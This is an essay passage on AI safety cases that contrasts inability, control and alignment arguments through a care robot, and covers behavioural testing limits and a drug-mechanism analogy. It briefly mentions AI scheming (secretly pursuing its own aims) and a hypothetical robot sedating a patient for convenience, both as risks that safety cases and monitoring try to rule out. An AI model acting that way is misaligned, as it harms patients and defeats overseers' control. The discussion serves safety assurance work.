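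OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It admits that they are difficult to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each level of capability brings new complexity. It still wants the best available argument now, and expects to revise its guidelines. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, was unsure that the measures would be enough, but thought that fully implementing them would greatly improve on existing practice. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by November the company had introduced safety cases and accepted that its new requirements would slow model releases.

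How much understanding a safety case needs depends on the kind of argument it contains. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) accepts a division into arguments from inability, control and alignment. Suppose a care home wants to be sure its robot will never sedate a patient just to keep her quiet. The home could argue from inability that the robot has no access to sedatives, or from control that the cabinet stays locked until a nurse approves the dose. It could also argue from alignment that the robot would not sedate anyone for that reason, even if it could.

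Only the argument from alignment depends on how the robot makes moral judgments, so the care home can prevent this particular harm without a theory of the robot's mind. Similarly, Arkin's governor can veto an attack without information about why another part of the weapon proposed it. But a locked cabinet will not make the robot notice the widow's grief. Much of what we want from a care robot is for it to do good, and arguments from inability and control can show only that it will not do certain bad things.

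Even these arguments need some understanding of how harm could happen. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* criticises the claim that an AI system could not cause harm by scheming, or secretly pursuing aims of its own, if it lacked stealth and awareness of its situation. Nobody had shown that every route to harm required both. The fuller safety case closed this gap by considering the routes separately and adding safeguards.

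OpenAI has since moved somewhat closer to the strong reading. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the company proposed on 30 November that the industry limit how far AI surpasses human abilities until developers can show sufficient safeguards. The first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. More powerful systems would have to wait for better monitoring, but not for a science of moral cognition.

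### Failures that behavioural tests miss

The choice between the two readings depends largely on whether knowledge of mechanisms predicts failures that behavioural tests miss. Behavioural tests do miss some. If a robot makes a serious mistake with probability *p* in each test, its chance of passing *n* independent tests without a mistake is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is about 5% when *p* is 3/*n*. After 3,000 perfect tests, we cannot confidently rule out a mistake rate of one in a thousand. At that rate, a robot that talked to patients 200 times a day would make a serious mistake about every five days. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble the robot's work, but they may omit cases it would meet there, such as a widow who keeps her curtains open.

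The allergy drug terfenadine shows how understanding a mechanism can help. Millions of people took it safely after its American approval in 1985, but a few developed dangerous heart rhythms, often when they also took certain antibiotics or antifungal drugs. Researchers found that those drugs stopped the liver from breaking terfenadine down, and that the excess blocked a channel that heart cells need to reset between beats. Drug companies could then test other medicines for the same effect in the laboratory before giving them to people.

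Nobody knows yet whether research on moral cognition can do this for machines. Researchers could find out by giving two teams the same care robot and budget. One team would test only the robot's behaviour, while the other could also examine its internal workings and use what psychologists know about how people recognise distress. Each team would list the situations in which it expected the robot to fail. Independent nurses would then stage all the situations, without knowing which team had suggested them, and record what the robot did. Researchers would need to repeat this with many robots and count false alarms as well as correct predictions, because a mistaken theory can be convincing, as it was with the heart drugs.

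If the team with access to the mechanism did no better, there would be little reason to delay approval until people understood the robot. If that team found serious failures that the other had missed, overseers should require an examination of the mechanism wherever they could. The strong reading would also need evidence that, without this understanding, neither better tests nor a nurse's supervision could keep the harm acceptably low. That might be true of a robot alone on a ward at night. But understanding a mechanism will often help by allowing testers to choose better tests. Once they suspect that the robot is relying on drawn curtains, they can open the curtains and see what it does.
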